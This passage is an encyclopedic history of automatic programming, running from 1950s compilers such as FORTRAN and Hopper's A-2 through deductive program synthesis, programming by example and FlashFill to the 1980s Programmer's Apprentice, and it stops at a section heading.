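# Automatic programming: from 1950s compilers to AI that writes code

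## Compilers sold as automatic programming, 1951 to 1960

Automatic programming means having a computer do part of the work of producing a program. Since about 1950 people have used the term for several different parts of that work, from translating a program into machine instructions to writing one from a request in ordinary language. In the 1950s it nearly always meant translation, and its most successful product was the compiler, which translates a program from one language into another, usually machine instructions.

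### Writing a program around 1950

Computers of that time followed lists of numerical instructions, each of which did something very small, such as adding the number in storage location 312 to a running total. Somebody had to write every instruction and decide where to store every number. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, John Backus justifiably called this work a "black art". One IBM machine of about 1948 to 1952 had a store of 150 words and read its instructions from paper tapes glued into loops. During one long calculation, an error kept appearing and disappearing at regular intervals, and for a long time nobody could explain it. Someone had glued a loop of data tape with a half twist, making a Möbius strip, so the machine read each number in reverse on every second pass.

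Grace Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, divided the job into six stages: analysis, programming, coding, debugging, production running and evaluation. Hopper directed programming research at the company division that made the UNIVAC computer. A mathematician or engineer did the analysis, choosing methods of approximation and working out how rounding errors would build up. For a commercial problem, a "systems man" wrote a statement in English that covered every eventuality. A programmer then fitted this plan to a particular computer and drew detailed flow charts, which a coder turned into a list of machine instructions. This history of the 1950s uses "coding" in that narrow sense. Hopper did not assign the last three stages to anyone, but she remarked that very few coders could write several hundred instructions without a mistake.

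She thought the computer could offer the analyst little more than a list of existing routines. But she thought it could take over coding, and might one day replace the coder "or release him to become a programmer".

### What the label covered by 1954

The simplest kind of automatic programming let programmers write names, called symbolic addresses, in place of numbered storage locations. An assembly program then worked out the numbers. Without it, inserting one instruction near the top of a program could mean renumbering everything below. According to Backus in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, this was all that many programmers in 1954 meant by the term. For others it meant fetching subroutines (ready-made pieces of program, such as one that computes a sine) from a library and filling in the addresses.

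Hopper sorted the more ambitious systems into interpretive, compiling and generative routines. Interpretive and compiling routines took in "pseudo-code", made-up instructions that people found easier than the machine's own.

An interpretive routine reads one pseudo-instruction and carries it out with a stored subroutine before reading the next. If the program repeats an instruction a thousand times, the routine translates it a thousand times. A compiling routine looks up the subroutines once, links them together and produces a complete program that can be run later. A generative routine produces one kind of program from a few specifications. Betty Holberton's sort generator for the UNIVAC, finished in 1951, took details such as the size of each item and the position of the key word and produced a sorting program.

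Interpreters were the most popular of these. Backus described them as giving the user a "synthetic" computer with better facilities than the physical machine. It usually had floating-point arithmetic, in which the computer tracks the position of the point in each number, and index registers, small counters for stepping through a list of data.

The compilers of the time had less in common with modern ones than the name suggests. Hopper's group first ran its A-0 compiler in May 1952, and by 1955 she had reported that its successor, A-2, had produced some finished, checked programs in three minutes. But Backus later examined a May 1954 description of A-2 and concluded that it mostly assembled existing routines, and that its users apparently still had to assign working storage by hand. He judged two other "compilers" from 1954 to be primitive assembly programs.

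That description of A-2 comes from a 15-paper symposium on automatic programming that the US Office of Naval Research held on 13 and 14 May 1954. The system described there that a present-day programmer would most easily recognise as a compiler accepted algebraic formulas and was the work of J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT. It took up less than three of the 28 pages in a paper on MIT's systems that Laning co-wrote, and it seems to have attracted little attention for years afterwards. Backus and his IBM colleague Harlan Herrick asked in their own paper whether a machine could translate a rich enough mathematical language into an economical enough program, cheaply enough to be worth doing.

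Skepticism about automatic programming was reasonable. The early systems slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, at a time when computer hours were very expensive. Programmers who had used them concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Some promoters added to the doubt by claiming that their systems had almost human powers of understanding what the user wanted, when they turned out to be clerical aids full of exceptions and restrictions. Backus also blamed the professional pride of programmers, whom he called a "priesthood" that did not want to let outsiders in.

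Backus was not a neutral witness, since in his account his own project, FORTRAN, finally proved the doubters wrong. He admitted that he was biased. He also admitted that he had told people for years that FORTRAN's algebraic notation came from a demonstration at MIT, until a letter he wrote in 1954 showed that he had the order of events wrong. The slowdown is not in dispute, though, as the MIT speakers put their own system's at about ten to one.

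### How FORTRAN turned a formula into fast code

Backus proposed FORTRAN, short for "formula translating system", to his manager at IBM in late 1953. It was for the company's next large scientific computer, the 704, which made the task much harder than before.

Earlier systems could produce inefficient code without slowing programs much, because most of the running time went on floating-point subroutines. Suppose a program spends 90 seconds in those subroutines and 10 seconds on housekeeping, such as counting loops and working out addresses. A translator that doubles the housekeeping time makes the program 10 per cent slower, and few people will mind. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in its circuits, about ten times faster, so the same program would need 9 seconds for arithmetic and 10 for housekeeping, and the same translator would lengthen the run from 19 seconds to 29. (The times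 are invented for illustration; the factor of ten is Backus's.) The 704 also had built-in index registers, so it already supplied most of what people had wanted from an interpreter. Backus's group believed that users might well refuse FORTRAN if, in its first months, its output ran only half as fast as hand-written code.

Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, explained the finished system with small examples. One root of a quadratic equation takes a single statement:

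`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `*` means multiply, `**` means raise to a power, and `SQRTF` is the square root. The translator breaks the formula into elementary operations and puts them in a workable order. It computes B/2.0 only once, although it occurs twice, and squares the result by multiplication, which is faster than using a general routine for powers.

Loops were the harder part. The statement `DO 5 I = 1, 1000` makes the machine repeat everything down to statement 5 a thousand times, with I going from 1 to 1000. Such a loop typically refers to entries in a table of numbers, such as the one in row I and column J. If the machine stores the table column by column, with K numbers in each column, the obvious way to find an entry is to multiply K by J and add I each time. If a loop moved along by one column at each step, a good human coder would just add K to the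 previous address. The translator looked for the same shortcut wherever a DO statement controlled the subscripts.

The translator then had to allocate the 704's three index registers. Its first stages produced code as if the supply were unlimited. A later stage simulated the program's flow, choosing randomly at branches, to estimate which stretches would run most often. The next stage assigned the three real registers so that most of the loading and storing happened in stretches that seldom ran.

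The translator had roughly 24,000 instructions, about 14,000 of them in the three stages that dealt with loops, flow and registers. So most of the labour went into making compiled programs compete with hand-written ones on speed. In late 1954 and early 1955 the group was telling customers that it would finish within about six months, but it did not distribute the system until April 1957.

### The promise and the first results

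IBM (1954) had set out its plans for FORTRAN in a preliminary report that November. The company wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It also expected the translated programs to run in about the same time as hand-coded ones. Backus later said this claim rested more on faith than on knowledge.

The claim about speed held up, but the claim about debugging did not, as an example on the first page of Backus and colleagues' 1957 paper shows. After a one-day course and some reading of the manual, a programmer wrote a program of 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The 704 compiled it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. He ran it and got a wrong answer. From the output he traced the mistake to one of his own statements, corrected it, compiled again and got the right result. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown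 time for debugging.

The paper cautions that one example chosen by the system's makers is a poor measure of the system's usefulness. That caution was justified, because the example yields about 21 machine instructions per statement, while the ratio ranged from about 4 to 20 across the first set of jobs and averaged 7 a year later. These later ratios exclude library subroutines, which the example's count of 1,000 instructions may include. Even so, the system did reduce coding time, by a factor of 4 to 20 according to the group's rough estimate.

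Backus later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. They expected so few errors that they gave the first version weak facilities for catching mistakes in how users wrote their statements. Hopper had predicted more accurately that automatic coding would remove coding errors but leave those "in the logic of the original statement of the problem". The programmer with the 47 statements, for example, had made an error that no translator could have corrected.

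### How much there was to save

If a share f of a job disappears and the rest stays the same, 1 − f of the work remains, and the job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast (or as cheaply). The gain therefore depends on f, and the two most careful sources of the period seem to give very different values for it.

In IBM's breakdown of the cost of solving a typical problem, coding and debugging took more than half of the customer's money. Of each dollar, more than 25 cents went on paying people to code and debug, about 25 cents on machine time for debugging, less than 25 cents on analysis and programming, and about 25 cents on running the finished program. IBM said coding and debugging usually took more than three quarters of the elapsed time. Hopper attributed 15 per cent of preparation time to coding and debugging, and the other 85 per cent to defining the problem, analysis and programming.

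| Estimate | What the share is a share of | f | Gain if coding and debugging vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cost | All spending on a problem, including machine time | over 0.50 | more than 2 |
| IBM, time | Elapsed time until the problem is solved | over 0.75 | more than 4 |
| Hopper | Time spent preparing the program | 0.15 | 1.18 |

A gain of four would change what a computing centre could do, while a gain of 1.18 would save slightly less than one week in six. The figures do not directly contradict each other, because IBM's counts money, while Hopper's counts elapsed time and leaves out the production run. The kind of work probably matters as well. IBM had in mind scientists and engineers who arrived with their equations, whereas Hopper was also thinking of businesses, where most of the work is setting down every rule and exception. She said in her talk that automatic coding could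 cut the time from flow chart to running program from weeks to minutes. If that stage took three weeks and made up 15 per cent of the preparation, automatic coding would still leave the other seventeen weeks.

She warned her audience that the new routines "cannot define a problem nor adapt it to a computer". Automatic programming, she said, did not mean that anyone could walk up to a machine, say "write my payroll checks" and push a button, which belonged to the "science-fiction future".

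If Backus remembered them correctly, some promoters of automatic programming in the 1950s forecast the end of programming, as every generation of them is commonly said to have done. But in the boldest well-documented promise of the decade, IBM offered to eliminate only coding and debugging, not analysis or programming. Hopper thought that coders might disappear but did not expect programmers to.

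Hopper saw that business users would be harder to serve than scientists, because "sine" means the same thing everywhere but "gross pay" would need a different subroutine in every company. She predicted that business users would get a pseudo-code close to plain English, and scientists one close to mathematics. COBOL, the business language that a committee of manufacturers and users drew up in 1959 and 1960 with the backing of the US Department of Defense, matched her prediction. Its designers wanted programs that read like English, so that people with little experience could write them and managers could follow them. English words made a payroll program easier to read, but each company still had to define gross pay for itself.

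### Compilers win and the label moves on

By 1958 IBM's promises for FORTRAN could be checked against measurements. In *Automatic Programming*, Backus reported on about 60 installations that had 66 IBM 704s between them. FORTRAN was producing more than half of their machine instructions about eighteen months after its release. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, kept careful cost records, which showed that a debugged instruction from FORTRAN cost about a quarter as much as one from symbolic machine code. Programming and debugging had made up between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. If that part of the cost falls to a quarter of its former size, the total falls by between 38 and 56 percent. IBM had promised to more than halve the cost, so it either came close or succeeded, even though programs still needed debugging.

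The success of compilers changed how people saw programming. Alan Perlis, in *Symposium on automatic programming*, told an international conference in 1959 that the field was concerned with turning "problem oriented command languages" into machine code, that is, with compilers. In the discussion, Klaus Samelson, a German pioneer of formula translation, argued that programmers should now learn to analyse problems mathematically rather than train as coders. A. J. Mayne, from Britain, said many programmers were still needed, especially in commerce, and that future ones would probably have to be more intelligent than those of his day. Saul Gorn thought the effort of writing a compiler, which he put at 30 man-years for one like FORTRAN, might shrink to three man-months within five years. Backus replied that much of that time had gone into making the output efficient, and that using one compiler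 to build another would not remove the need for that work.

*The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) counted about 20 languages up to 1957 and described the growth that followed as explosive. Once most programmers wrote in such languages, the work was just called programming, and "automatic programming" could mean whatever the computer could not yet do. David Parnas later said the term had always been a polite name for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available. Coding in Hopper's sense dwindled as a separate job, but the number of programmers grew through the 1960s and 1970s. Halving the cost of writing a program lowers total spending only if people order fewer than twice as many programs, and as computers spread they ordered far more than that.

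## Programs derived from proofs and examples, 1957 to 2020

FORTRAN translated formulas into fast machine code, but a person still had to work out the formulas. To write a program that sorted a list, for example, a programmer had to know a method for sorting. From the late 1950s, a few researchers tried to automate this step too. They wanted to write a specification, which states what a program must do but not how, and have a computer find an algorithm that met it. Researchers call this program synthesis, and it became one of the main meanings of automatic programming.

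*Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an undated proposal from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, presented program synthesis as the next step after assemblers, compilers and optimizers. These had been taking over human tasks, so it seemed "inevitable" that computers would eventually design algorithms too. But this step was much larger than the earlier ones. A compiler has a rule for each kind of statement in its language, and the programmer has already chosen the method. Nobody has a rule that turns "find the shortest route" into a way of finding it. SRI admitted that the synthesis programs of the time performed poorly compared with humans, and partly blamed weak theorem provers.

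### Herbert Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a bolder forecast. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay on such forecasts, quotes his 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of any human job, which would include programming.

Willison (2025) reproduced a comment in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng quoted Simon as writing in the 1960s that the programming occupation was far more likely to "become extinct" than to become "all-powerful". Simon added that computers would increasingly program themselves. This is the plainest forecast of the end of programming from that period, but Simon was only comparing two extreme outcomes, and he gave no date in the quoted words.

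Simon was more careful about what people would still do well. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses a 1960 essay in which he imagined the corporation of 1985. Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground. Finding an algorithm is flexible problem-solving, so by this reasoning it should have been among the later tasks to be automated.

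Simon had also tried to automate programming. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, his Heuristic Compiler of 1961 was apparently the first system with even simple abilities in automatic programming. People had been using FORTRAN for four years by then, so this description makes sense only if compilers no longer count as automatic programming.

### From circuits to theorem provers

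In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed a precise version of the problem for electronic circuits. Given a logical condition that links a stream of input signals to a stream of output signals, the task is to construct a circuit that always satisfies the condition, or to show that no circuit can. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber found a general procedure for this in 1969. It worked because Church's circuits have a fixed, finite memory and the logic for describing them is limited. No procedure can do the same for all programs, because it would have to settle every question about whole numbers, which logicians had proved impossible in the 1930s. Anyone who wanted to synthesise ordinary programs therefore had to search for them, with no guarantee of success.

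In 1969 Cordell Green, and separately Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee, used automatic theorem provers to search for programs. They had the prover show that a suitable output exists for every permitted input, and then extracted a program from the proof. This method, called deductive synthesis, needs a constructive proof, one that gives a way to find the output. The usual proof that any 367 people include two who share a birthday would not be enough, because it doesn't show how to find them.

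These provers relied on resolution, a rule that combines two statements by cancelling a part they share. Resolution was poorly suited to mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every number by showing that it holds for each number if it holds for all smaller ones. This was a serious weakness because the loops in a program derived from a proof come from induction. Similarly, a recursive program solves a problem by calling itself on smaller problems and using the answers.

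Waldinger and Zohar Manna, of Stanford, then tried to derive programs without relying mainly on a theorem prover. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) described DEDALUS, a working system that used over one hundred rules to rewrite a specification step by step until it became a program. Many of the rules stated facts about numbers, lists or sets, and a few stated principles of programming, such as when to introduce a recursive call.

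DEDALUS still needed a theorem prover, for instance to show that its programs would stop. It also needed special machinery for recursion, for choices between cases, and for goals with several conditions. By the time the DEDALUS paper appeared in a journal, the system's inventors, Manna and Waldinger, had already designed a replacement that handled all of this as theorem proving. They described it in a 1978 memo, *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, and a 1980 journal version.

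### Deriving a program for division

Every specification in this method has the same form:

`f(a) = find z such that R(a, z), where P(a)`

P describes the permitted inputs and R describes how the output must relate to the input. One of the memo's two complete examples is a program `div(i, j)` that divides one whole number by another and drops the remainder:

`div(i, j) = find y such that, for some z, i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j, where 0 ≤ i and 0 < j`

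Here y is the quotient and z is the remainder. Anyone could check an answer against the specification, but it contains no method for finding one.

The proof takes the form of a table. Each row holds either an assertion, which one may take as true, or a goal, which one is trying to prove. A goal's row can also have an output entry, a piece of program that gives a correct answer whenever that goal is true. Four kinds of rule add new rows:

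- Splitting rules break a statement such as "A and B" into its parts.
- Transformation rules replace an expression with an equal one, such as 0·v with 0.
- Resolution combines two rows that share a part. If both have output entries, the new entry is an "if … then … else".
- The induction rule adds the assumption that the program already works on smaller inputs.

When a rule fills in a variable to make two expressions match, it makes the same change in the output entry, so the program takes shape as the proof proceeds. The proof is finished when a goal becomes "true" and its output entry uses only operations available in the programming language.

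The original derivation has 19 rows, which shrink to eight if the small steps go together:

| Row | Assertion or goal | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assertion: 0 ≤ i and 0 < j | | Specification |
| 2 | Goal: i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j | y | Specification |
| 3 | Goal: i = z and 0 ≤ z and z < j | 0 | Row 2 with y = 0 |
| 4 | Goal: i < j | 0 | Row 3 with z = i |
| 5 | Goal: i − j = w·j + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j | w + 1 | Row 2 with y = w + 1 |
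| 6 | Assertion: div is correct for all inputs smaller than (i, j) | | Induction |
| 7 | Goal: j ≤ i | div(i − j, j) + 1 | Rows 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Goal: true | if i < j then 0 else div(i − j, j) + 1 | Rows 4 and 7 |

Rows 3 and 4 cover the easy case, where the first number, i, is smaller than the second, j, and the answer is 0. If y is 0, the rule 0·v = 0 applies to the product y·j, which leaves i = z. Since i is already known from row 1 to be non-negative, the only condition left is i < j.

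Row 5 instead uses the fact that (u + 1)·v equals u·v + v, which applies to y·j if y is w + 1 for some number w. Subtracting j from both sides then gives the goal in row 2, with i − j in place of i and w in place of y. The method uses induction when a goal repeats in this way. If div works for smaller inputs, w can be div(i − j, j).

That step needs two checks. The new inputs must be permitted ones, so i − j must not be negative. They must also be smaller in a sense that cannot go on for ever, or the program might never stop. Comparing the first numbers is enough, because j is positive and so i − j is always less than i. All that remains is the condition in row 7, that j is no greater than i. Since either i < j or j ≤ i, resolution can join rows 4 and 7 into a complete program:

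`div(i, j) = if i < j then 0 else div(i − j, j) + 1`

To divide 7 by 3, the program calls itself on 4 and 3, because 7 is not less than 3. Since 4 is not less than 3 either, it calls itself on 1 and 3, which gives 0. It adds 1 for each of the two earlier calls and returns 2. The same proof yields a remainder program if the output column tracks z instead of y. For 7 and 3, that program returns 1.

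Manna and Waldinger carried out this derivation by hand. They wrote in the memo that no implementation existed, and they did not address how to direct the deductions. A computer could have performed each step, including the matching, substitution and bookkeeping, but the two researchers chose which facts about arithmetic to supply and which step to take next. They also reported that DEDALUS, the best system they had running, could not derive either of their complete examples. The second was a program that finds the last element of a list, which a beginner might write in a few minutes.

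### Objections to deductive synthesis

In *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992), Charles Rich and Richard Waters judged the approach mostly unfavourably. They had spent years on a rival project, the Programmer's Apprentice, but their objections hold up well when applied to the division example.

They argued that a prover must choose among many possible steps at every point, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Fifteen of the 19 rows in the original derivation came from applying rules. If ten steps were possible each time (an invented figure), there would be 10<sup>15</sup> sequences to try, although many would produce the same rows in a different order.

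Manna and Waldinger partly addressed this with a test that rules out many useless combinations in advance. In the memo's illustration, a certain pair of rows can be resolved in four ways, and the test permits only the one that leads somewhere. Suppose such tests cut the choices at each step from ten to two. A 15-step proof would then have about 33,000 possible sequences, which a computer can easily search, but a 150-step proof would have more than 10<sup>45</sup>. Pruning therefore makes somewhat longer proofs possible, but not the proofs needed for programs of realistic size. In practice, as Rich and Waters noted, systems asked the user for advice, and someone who wants to avoid programming probably doesn't want to guide a theorem prover.

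Formal specifications are also hard to write. Rich and Waters gave the example of a program that finds the value of an octal (base-eight) number in a string of characters. They could describe it in two English sentences, but describing it in logic took a dense set of conditions on positions in the string, and they admitted it was far from obvious that these conditions picked out the number's value.

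Deriving a program from a proof is more useful for some programs than for others. The specification for division is longer than the finished program, so anyone who could write the specification could surely have written the program. Sorting suits the method better. Its specification has just two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, while a fast sorting program is longer and easier to get wrong. But if someone forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, and the proof of this is very short. A proof guarantees only that the program matches its specification, so Hopper's warning about errors in the original statement of the problem applies here as much as it did to compilers.

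Rich and Waters thought efficiency was a more fundamental problem than search, because nothing in theorem proving favours a proof that gives a fast program. The division program, for example, works by repeated subtraction, so it calls itself 333,333 times to divide 1,000,000 by 3. A proof based on repeatedly doubling the divisor would have produced a program that meets the same specification in 19 calls, but that proof is more complicated.

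Manna and Waldinger suggested using a clear but slow program as the specification for a faster one. In their example, the obvious program for reversing a list reverses everything after the first item and then attaches that item at the end, copying the reversed part each time. For 1,000 items, this takes about 500,000 copying steps. Their method can derive a version that moves items one at a time onto a second list, in about 1,000 steps. They conceded that without extra criteria, the method could not ensure that a new program would be faster.

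### Success in narrow domains

Rich and Waters expected deduction to remain useful for proving simple theorems in combination with other methods. The best results of the 1990s came from systems of roughly this kind.

Douglas Smith built KIDS at the Kestrel Institute in California. The user picked a general plan for the algorithm, such as splitting a problem into parts and combining the answers. KIDS used deduction to work out the details that made the plan fit the specification, and the user then selected ways to speed up the result. In 1993 Smith and Eduardo Parra reported that they had used KIDS to derive a program for military transport that scheduled 15,460 separate movements in 71 seconds. So deductive synthesis could produce fast programs, provided that an expert chose the kind of algorithm and the optimizations.

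Amphion, which NASA researchers developed in the early 1990s with Waldinger and others at SRI, required much less of its users. A planetary scientist drew a diagram of a problem, showing for instance a spacecraft, a planet and the light passing between them. A theorem prover then proved that the quantity the scientist wanted existed, and the proof yielded a FORTRAN program made of calls to a library of solar-system routines. The scientist never had to look at the proof. Hopper's first compilers had also linked ready-made subroutines, but the programmer had to specify which ones, whereas Amphion's prover selected them.

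Amphion avoided most of the difficulties of the general method. Its programs were sequences of calls to trusted subroutines, so the proofs required little induction, and specialists had already written down the relevant facts about the solar system. They would have had to repeat that work for every new subject.

From the 2000s, many researchers replaced general theorem provers with solvers, fast programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. In Armando Solar-Lezama's Sketch system, a programmer writes most of a program and leaves gaps, and the solver tries to fill them so that the program meets the specification.

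### Programs from examples

In programming by example, the user supplies some inputs with the outputs they should produce, and the system looks for a program that fits. The user doesn't have to write a formal specification. Rich and Waters write that work on this was ad hoc until Phillip Summers gave it theoretical foundations in 1977, and that most later researchers built on his approach.

Summers looked for a pattern in how each output depends on its input. Take three examples: the list [A] gives A, [A B] gives B, and [A B C] gives C. The first output is the head of the list, meaning its first item. The second is the head of the tail, meaning the head of what remains after removing the first item. The third is the head of the tail of the tail. Each expression is the previous one applied to the tail, which suggests a recursive program:

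`last(l) = if tail(l) is empty then head(l) else last(tail(l))`

Manna and Waldinger derived this same program in their memo from a specification of "last element". Three examples were much easier to write, but they do not determine which program the user wanted. A program that returns the third item of any list with at least three items, and the last item of any shorter list, would fit the examples equally well.

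Examples become more ambiguous as programs become more complicated. Rich and Waters listed six examples for their octal program, such as "132" giving 90 and "2.6" giving −1, the signal for an invalid input. A reader has to guess that the first involves base eight. The examples also don't show how to handle a plus sign, a leading zero or two numbers separated by a blank. Adding more examples removes some of the ambiguity, but eventually writing a specification becomes easier. Rich and Waters concluded that programming by example "now appears to be of only theoretical interest".

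They allowed that examples might still be useful alongside another kind of specification, or in a narrow domain where the possible programs were highly restricted.

FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, successfully derives programs from examples. If a user types "Hopper, G." next to "Grace Hopper" in a column of full names, FlashFill works out a rule and fills in the remaining rows. Sumit Gulwani, who published the method in 2011, restricted the search to a small language for cutting up and joining pieces of text. Many programs can still fit a single example, so his method stores them all in a compact form and ranks them, preferring those that are likely to generalise. Users can see the results at once and correct any wrong row. They don't have to write or read a program, but the task must be a fairly simple rearrangement of text.

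## The Programmer's Apprentice and the arguments of the 1980s

Thirty years before FlashFill, companies were selling tools to people who wanted programs but had no programmer to write them. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) reported that there were too few programmers and systems analysts to meet demand. Large and small companies were therefore letting staff in other departments write their own queries, reports and sometimes whole applications. The consultant James Martin gave the movement a slogan with the title of his book, *Application development without programmers* (1982). He also popularised the term "fourth-generation language" for a language in which users describe the result they want, such as a table of sales by region, and leave the steps to the computer.

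These languages saved work, but mostly for programmers. Green (1984), in *Productivity in the Forth Generation*, described severalfold gains in productivity at six organisations, though he had picked them as success stories. *Fourth Generation Languages and End Users*, a study of seven organisations, found that very few end users worked with the languages directly, and that managers had not considered end users when choosing a language. By 1992, Rich and Waters estimated, perhaps ten thousand sites had a fourth-generation language, but COBOL was in no danger of being replaced, because the new languages ran slowly and worked badly with existing programs. Only the simplest tools, for querying a database and printing reports, let people manage without a programmer.

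### The Last One

David James, a bankrupt former millionaire who had learned BASIC on a short course, and Scotty Bambury, a tyre dealer, named their British program generator The Last One to suggest that nobody would need to write another program after it. Tebbutt (1981) introduced it to readers of the magazine *Personal Computer World* in an article also titled *The Last One*.

The user described the data files, then built an outline of the program from menus. An outline for sorting a Christmas-card list had eight steps: open the file, go to its start, sort it, read a name, jump to step 8 if there are no more names, output the name, jump back to step 4, and stop. By choosing the jump back to step 4, the user was writing a loop. The Last One then asked for missing details and generated a program in BASIC. Tebbutt watched it produce programs of 100 to 200 lines in five or six minutes. He called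 them "absolutely bug free", but added that if one didn't work, there must be a logical fault in the user's design. FORTRAN users had faced the same kind of error.

Tebbutt, the product's most enthusiastic reviewer, knew this and wrote that it was aimed at system designers and analyst-programmers. He forecast the end of coding in roughly Hopper's sense. He thought that pure coders would have to change jobs, but that cheaper software would sell so many computers that the industry would need more people.

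The results were modest. Library Systems Newsletter's *Micro program generators proliferate* (1982) reported that such generators usually doubled productivity compared with BASIC, after about a month of practice. It added that already knowing BASIC helped considerably, and that buying a finished package was still better if a suitable one existed. By the time *The last one* (1999) appeared in the journal *Work Study*, the product was a half-forgotten example of hype.

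### An apprentice for programmers

At MIT in the 1970s, Charles Rich, Howard Shrobe and Richard Waters set out to help programmers rather than replace them. They imagined a Programmer's Apprentice that would act like a knowledgeable junior colleague, handling routine work, catching blunders, and asking questions only about the unusual parts of a design.

The group started from the idea that experienced programmers usually recognise a familiar problem and reuse a familiar solution, which the group called a cliché. They seldom reason from first principles, as a theorem prover must. In *The Programmer's Apprentice*, Rich and Waters (1986) illustrated the idea with a business letter. It has roles, such as the recipient's address and the greeting, whose contents change from letter to letter. A fixed framework determines where they go on the page, and constraints connect them. For example, the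 greeting must name the person in the address.

Programming clichés could be as small as "keep only the positive numbers" or as broad as "these programs never get stuck waiting for each other". An ordinary subroutine library cannot hold most of them, because "keep only the positive numbers" is usually a test inside a larger loop, and a subroutine that adds two tables of numbers must be written for one way of storing them.

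The group therefore devised a notation called the Plan Calculus. Its plan diagrams are flowcharts that show both the order of operations and where each piece of data goes, without using any particular programming language. The diagram for absolute value has a box that tests whether a number is below zero, a box that negates it, and a box where the two paths rejoin. Logical annotations give the conditions that must be true before and after each operation. An overlay links two diagrams, typically a specification and a way of implementing it, and marks which parts correspond.

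One overlay shows how to implement "push", which adds an item to the front of a list. By the specification, the head of the new list must be the new item and its tail must be the old list. The implementation keeps the items in numbered slots, with an index that gives the slot of the head. Lowering the index by one gives the tail, and an index of 0 means an empty list. Suppose slots 1 and 2 contain 7 and 4, and the index is 2, so that the list is (4, 7). To push 5, the program raises the index to 3 and stores 5 in slot 3. The head is now 5, and lowering the index gives (4, 7) again, as the specification requires. (At one point Rich and Waters write that the index goes down, but only adding one fits their definitions.)

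Somebody has to prove this overlay correct only once, whereas a deductive system would have to find the proof each time. Systems can also use overlays both to write code and to analyse it. With this one, a system can write the code for a push, or recognise that two lines in an existing program, one raising an index and the other storing a value, together make up a push. Linda Wills later built a program that identified clichés in existing code.

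### Five commands, 55 lines

The group's main working prototype was KBEmacs, an extension of the text editor Emacs. It kept a plan alongside the program text and updated each when the programmer changed the other. In the published demonstration, a programmer gave five commands in stilted English. In the first, the programmer asked for a "simple report" called UNIT_REPAIR_REPORT. In the others, the programmer specified which records to go through, how to ask the user for a unit and what title to print, and told KBEmacs to leave out the summary. KBEmacs produced 55 lines of Ada, a language that the US Department of Defense had commissioned.

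KBEmacs also worked out some details that nobody had specified. The cliché contains a rule that the last line on which an entry may start is 66 minus the combined length of an entry and the summary. Each repair took two lines and there was no summary, so KBEmacs set the limit at 64. If the programmer later changed the layout of an entry, the limit would change too.

The impressive ratio of eleven lines per command excludes the definition of the simple-report cliché, which takes about 50 lines of specially annotated Ada. The method therefore saves almost no work on a single report. It is useful when a company needs dozens of similar reports and someone has already built the library. Rich and Waters called building the library an "unavoidably costly task". KBEmacs also could not detect contradictions in the programmer's requests.

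### A book or a copy of a book

A second prototype, the Requirements Apprentice, looked for such contradictions as a systems analyst turned a vague request into a precise one. In the published session, which paraphrases the analyst's input in readable English, the analyst describes a database for a university library. The system started with no knowledge of libraries, but it had a cliché for a "repository", which contains items, has patrons and staff, and lets people add and remove things.

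The analyst declared that a library is a repository of books, and that an ISBN, the number publishers give to each edition, uniquely identifies a book. After defining "check out" and "check in", the analyst added "unshelf", which removes the book with a given ISBN, and "unshelf all", which removes the set of all books with a given ISBN. The Requirements Apprentice reported a conflict because it had a built-in rule that two terms should not mean the same thing unless the analyst has declared them synonyms. If an ISBN identifies exactly one book, the set of all books with that ISBN has one member, so the two operations are the same.

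The analyst then saw the real mistake, which was using "book" for both a title and a physical copy. A library may own six copies with the same ISBN. The mistake was already in the benchmark problem on which Rich and Waters based the session. The analyst introduced the term "copy of book", and the system went through the earlier statements and prompted the analyst to choose where to substitute it. The library's items became copies, but an ISBN still identified a book.

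This is probably the project's best result, because it dealt with errors that compilers and theorem provers do not catch. But the system found only the conflict, and a person had to work out what it meant. When the analyst asked for an explanation, the full chain of reasoning was too long to be useful, and even the list of premises had more than twenty entries.

### Why the Apprentice stayed in the laboratory

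In *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, Shrobe, Katz and Davis (2015) credited the project with showing that routine software consists largely of clichés and that a computer can recognise them. They admitted that it never delivered a practical assistant, and called the original idea "at least as wildly optimistic as it was visionary". A useful Apprentice needed a large library of clichés, each analysed in advance, and had to understand the speech and rough sketches used between colleagues.

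They mainly blamed the technology of the time. Computers had become about 50,000 times more powerful since the early 1970s, theorem provers had improved, and huge collections of programs were available online. They thought machine learning might extract common patterns from those collections and fill at least part of the library automatically. As one of the project's founders, Shrobe had some reason to blame the technology rather than the idea, but the effort needed to build the library by hand does support that explanation.

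Their own new prototype was small. When a user connected a camera to a disk drive in a diagram, it reported a mismatch, because cameras produce arrays of pixels while disks accept sequences of bytes. While writing the conversion code, it prompted the user to choose between processing the image by rows or by columns, and then to give a reason. The user answered that rows were faster, and the system stored the reason for whoever had to change the program later. Programmers rarely write such reasons down, because it interrupts their work and mostly benefits somebody else.

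### Three features, of which a system could have two

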